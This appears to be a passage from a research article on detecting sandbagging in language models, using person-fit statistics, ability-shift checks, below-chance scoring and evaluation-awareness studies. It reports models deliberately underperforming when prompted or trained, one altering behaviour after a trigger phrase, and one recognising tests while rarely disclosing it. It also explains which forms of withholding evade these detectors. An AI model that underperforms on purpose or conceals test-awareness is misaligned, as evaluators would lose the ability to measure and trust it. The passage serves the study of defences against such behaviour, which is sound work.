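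The third state allows for deliberate errors, but the answers may not reveal them. If *w* equals *g*, the last two terms have the same form, so no sequence of answers favours one of those states over the other. Suppose the evaluator starts with probabilities of 45% for able and trying, 5% for withholding and 50% for unable, with a guess probability of 25%. The model then gets two out of ten problems right. This practically rules out the first state and keeps the other two at their original ratio of 1 to 10, so the probability of withholding rises to 9.1%. A thousand more problems with 25% right would leave it at 9.1%. After the first ten problems, an evaluator using only two states would put the probability that the model has the skill at about one in a million.

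The same problem arises with a continuous ability. A model with ability 2 might answer each item correctly with the same probability as a model with ability 0. Each response pattern is then as likely as it would be if the model's ability really were 0, so *uniform* withholding of this kind cannot be detected from the pattern. As *Propensities Please* (2026) notes, sandbagging is hard to detect because it is defined relative to a capability that the evaluator may not know.

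Withholding across a whole test is easier to detect if the model fails a random half of the problems it could solve. Its success rate would then level off at about 50% even on the easiest ones, which looks like a very high slip probability. A slip probability that high is unusual for a model that also solves hard problems.

### Failing easy items and passing hard ones

A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a respondent's pattern of answers is, given the respondent's estimated ability. Suppose two language models each solve three of the same six fraction problems. If the problems discriminate equally well, the models have the same estimated ability and the same predicted chance of solving each problem.

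| Problem | Predicted chance | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | 0.90 | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.70 | Right | Right |
| 4 | 0.30 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | 0.10 | Wrong | Right |
| 6 | 0.05 | Wrong | Right |

Multiplying the chances gives model A's pattern a probability of 0.36 and model B's a probability of 0.000012, about 29,000 times lower. A common statistic, *l*z, puts this on a standard scale. Write *L* for the probability of the observed pattern. Then

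*l*z = [ln *L* − expected value of ln *L*] / standard deviation of ln *L*

For a respondent of the estimated ability, ln *L* has an expected value of −2.27 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Model A has ln *L* = −1.03 and an *l*z of 0.9, which is ordinary. Model B has ln *L* = −11.31 and an *l*z of −6.4, which is extremely improbable.

A low value could mean that Model B is withholding answers to easy problems, that it has memorised the two hardest ones, or that the answer key is wrong for the first two.

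### Selective and uniform caution

In their study of safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether *l*z could detect models that change their behaviour under evaluation. They used 196 harmful requests from HarmBench. A system prompt told each model that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every request, only to the kind of harm the model usually handled worst, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the cutoff at −0.87, and 10% of 171 ordinary models scored below it. The test did not use the same model's normal answers.

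| When the model was to be cautious | Runs below the cutoff |
|---|---|
| On its weakest category of harm | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| After a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every request | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The selective changes stood out because a model that refuses hard cases in one category while complying with easier requests elsewhere resembles model B. The test mostly missed the uniform change, flagging it in 11 of 31 runs. Seven of those detections came from the ten runs in which the prompt offered an incentive. The other four came from the remaining 21 runs, where about two false alarms would be expected. In a summary of the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that a uniformly altered model "simply looked like a normal model with a different ability."

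Because there were few runs, the 90% figure is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 75% to 97%. The 10% false-positive rate also matters if withholding is rare. If one model in a hundred withholds selectively and the test catches 90% of those, about 8% of the models it flags are withholding, so a flag is only a reason to examine a model further.

HarmBench rewards refusals, so the extra caution raised the models' scores. The study calls this sandbagging, but no model had to conceal any knowledge. The results show that the test can detect altered behaviour, but concealing a skill would require the opposite change, from right answers to wrong ones, and a model might make those errors less conspicuously.

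Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, come closer to testing concealed knowledge. They trained a small Qwen model to score lower on multiple-choice questions, then compared it with a naturally weaker Qwen model of similar accuracy (about 75% against 73%). The weaker model solved 15% of the hardest third of the questions, while the altered one solved 41% but missed more of the easy ones. Person-fit statistics are designed to detect this kind of pattern. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because Gan and colleagues estimated difficulty from only twelve sets of answers. Two of those came from the weaker model, so questions it failed were more likely to count as hard.

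### Comparing a model with its earlier results

An evaluator who already has an ability estimate for a model can check whether a new estimate differs from it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated ability from 40 items and flagged any run that differed from the earlier estimate by more than the measurement error expected from a 40-item test. Uniform caution had raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69, on a scale where the standard deviation between models is about 1. The check caught 84% of these runs, including every no-incentive uniform run that *l*z had missed.

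The check is less useful for selective caution, which shifted estimated ability by only 0.24 to 0.35, but those are the runs that *l*z detects. Flagging runs that failed either test detected 94% to 97% of runs in each of the three groups. The combination must produce at least as many false alarms as *l*z alone, so its false-positive rate is above 10% unless the second check adds none.

A change in ability can also have an innocent explanation, since a company can replace or update the model behind a service without changing the service's name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one service's scored answers to 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions differed from those of two months earlier, while repeated runs differed on only 2.0%. They also tested a third method, which compares a service's individual answers with stored ones to check which model it is running. On 500 chosen items, it identified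 13 of 14 distinct models. A mismatch would not show whether the company had changed the model or the model had changed its behaviour.

These methods all need data from before the test. Person-fit requires each item's difficulty and discrimination, estimated from many other models, and the second check requires an earlier result from the same model. If the model was already withholding correct answers when the evaluator collected that result, the second check may find no change.

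### Scores below chance

A single score can reveal withholding if *w* is lower than *g*, because the model then does worse than one that lacks the skill. Clinical psychologists use this idea to detect people who feign memory loss or other impairments. They give a multiple-choice test, usually with two options per question. Someone who really can't remember should get about half right by guessing, so a score well below half suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them.

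For 100 questions with four options, a model that guesses at random gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The chance that it gets *m* or fewer right is

P(*X* ≤ *m*) = Σ C(100, *i*) × 0.25ⁱ × 0.75¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 0 to *m*

where C(100, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* answers are right.

| Right answers | Probability from guessing |
|---|---|
| 18 or fewer | 6.3% |
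| 17 or fewer | 3.8% |
| 14 or fewer | 0.5% |
| 10 or fewer | 0.01% |

The threshold is therefore 17 at the conventional 5% level and 14 at the 1% level. A model that avoids every right answer it knows and guesses on the rest must know 32 of the answers to score 17 on average. Even then, it would score 17 or lower only about half the time. Cacioli (2026) notes in *Below-Chance Blindness* that below-chance scores are rare even among people who are faking, and that clinicians combine several tests.

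The calculation assumes that a model without the knowledge picks options independently of which one is right. An uneven answer key changes the threshold. If D is the right answer to only 23.7% of the questions, as in Gan and colleagues' test, a model that always answers D scores 23.7% without knowing anything. Gan and colleagues show that no strategy unrelated to the right answers has an expected score below the share of questions whose answer is the least common correct letter.

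Misleading options are a more serious problem, because they can attract models that don't know the answer. The models in Vendrow and colleagues' study named the first of two events when asked for the second. They scored far below chance but showed no sign of withholding answers. An evaluator should therefore check how weaker models do on the same questions before treating a low score as evidence of hidden knowledge.

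### What models do when told to fail

Cacioli gave three small models (roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters) 2,000 difficult ten-option questions. When told explicitly to underperform, none of the models scored significantly below the 10% chance level in any of four subjects. The lowest score was 15.6%.

The three models failed to score below chance for different reasons. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini largely did not follow the instruction to do badly, and gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama-3-8B changed its answers but shifted towards particular positions in the list, choosing E 32% of the time and F 26%. On physics questions whose right answer was E, the instruction raised Llama's accuracy by 33 percentage points.

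When Cacioli asked Qwen and Phi to choose the least likely option, their scores fell as low as 2.4% and 3.0%. So the below-chance test can detect when small models avoid right answers, but a general instruction to underperform didn't produce this behavior.

Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, rotated the options to test whether the concentration on E and F came from how the test's writers had arranged them. Llama chose E for 51% of the questions before the rotation and 50% after. After the rotation, it got 72% right when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. The model seldom chose A at all, so the low figure for A is not evidence that it was avoiding the correct answer.

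The evidence on individual questions was less clear. Llama chose the same letter after the rotation on only 37% of them, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as the threshold for confirming a fixed position habit. On another 20%, it chose the same option in its new position. The habit seems to shape the overall distribution of answers without determining each one.

A model's answers can also favor one position and still reflect its capability. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), two Llama models told to underperform put 50% and 64% of their answers in a single position. They were still more likely to be right on questions they had solved under normal instructions than on those they had not. An evaluator who discarded those answers as position preference would lose information about the models' capability.

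Larger models behaved differently in Gan and colleagues' study. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro normally scored about 97% on 250 four-option questions. When told to get only a small share right, both scored 1.2%, or three correct answers. If they guessed on questions they couldn't answer, a score that low implies they knew about 95% of the answers, close to their normal scores. Misleading options can't explain the drop, because the models had answered the same questions correctly without the instruction.

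But a large model can underperform without scoring below chance. When told to answer like a beginner, GPT-5.6 scored 32%, down from 97%, and spread its answers fairly evenly over the four letters. Neither the below-chance test nor a check for favoured positions would flag that result. An evaluator who had the 97% score would notice the drop immediately.

All of these models were following a prompt, except the small Qwen model that Gan and colleagues trained to score lower. None had been trained to escape detection. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a harder test, which evaluated ten detection methods. It was an auditing game in which one side trained models to underperform and the other tried to identify them. Cacioli reports that methods relying on accuracy alone failed because the trained models successfully imitated weaker ones. This is a practical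 example of the case in which *w* equals *g*.

### Can models tell that they are being tested?

A model that hides its ability only during tests has to recognise when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from an evaluation or from real use. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above the chance level of 0.5. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

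These figures measure how well models recognize tests when asked. A model might not consider the question during an ordinary test, and the method assumes that it answers honestly. What a model volunteers can also be a poor guide to what it recognizes. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

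Recognising a test doesn't necessarily lead a model to behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. Studies that manipulated models' awareness of tests, summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), found effects that varied in size and direction between models and were sometimes close to zero. Even so, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

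A model's ability to recognise tests also weakens the comparison with its earlier results. If it recognises every test and withholds correct answers on all of them, its past scores are as misleading as its current one. The evaluator would need a baseline of scored answers from ordinary use, on tasks that gave the model no sign of a test.
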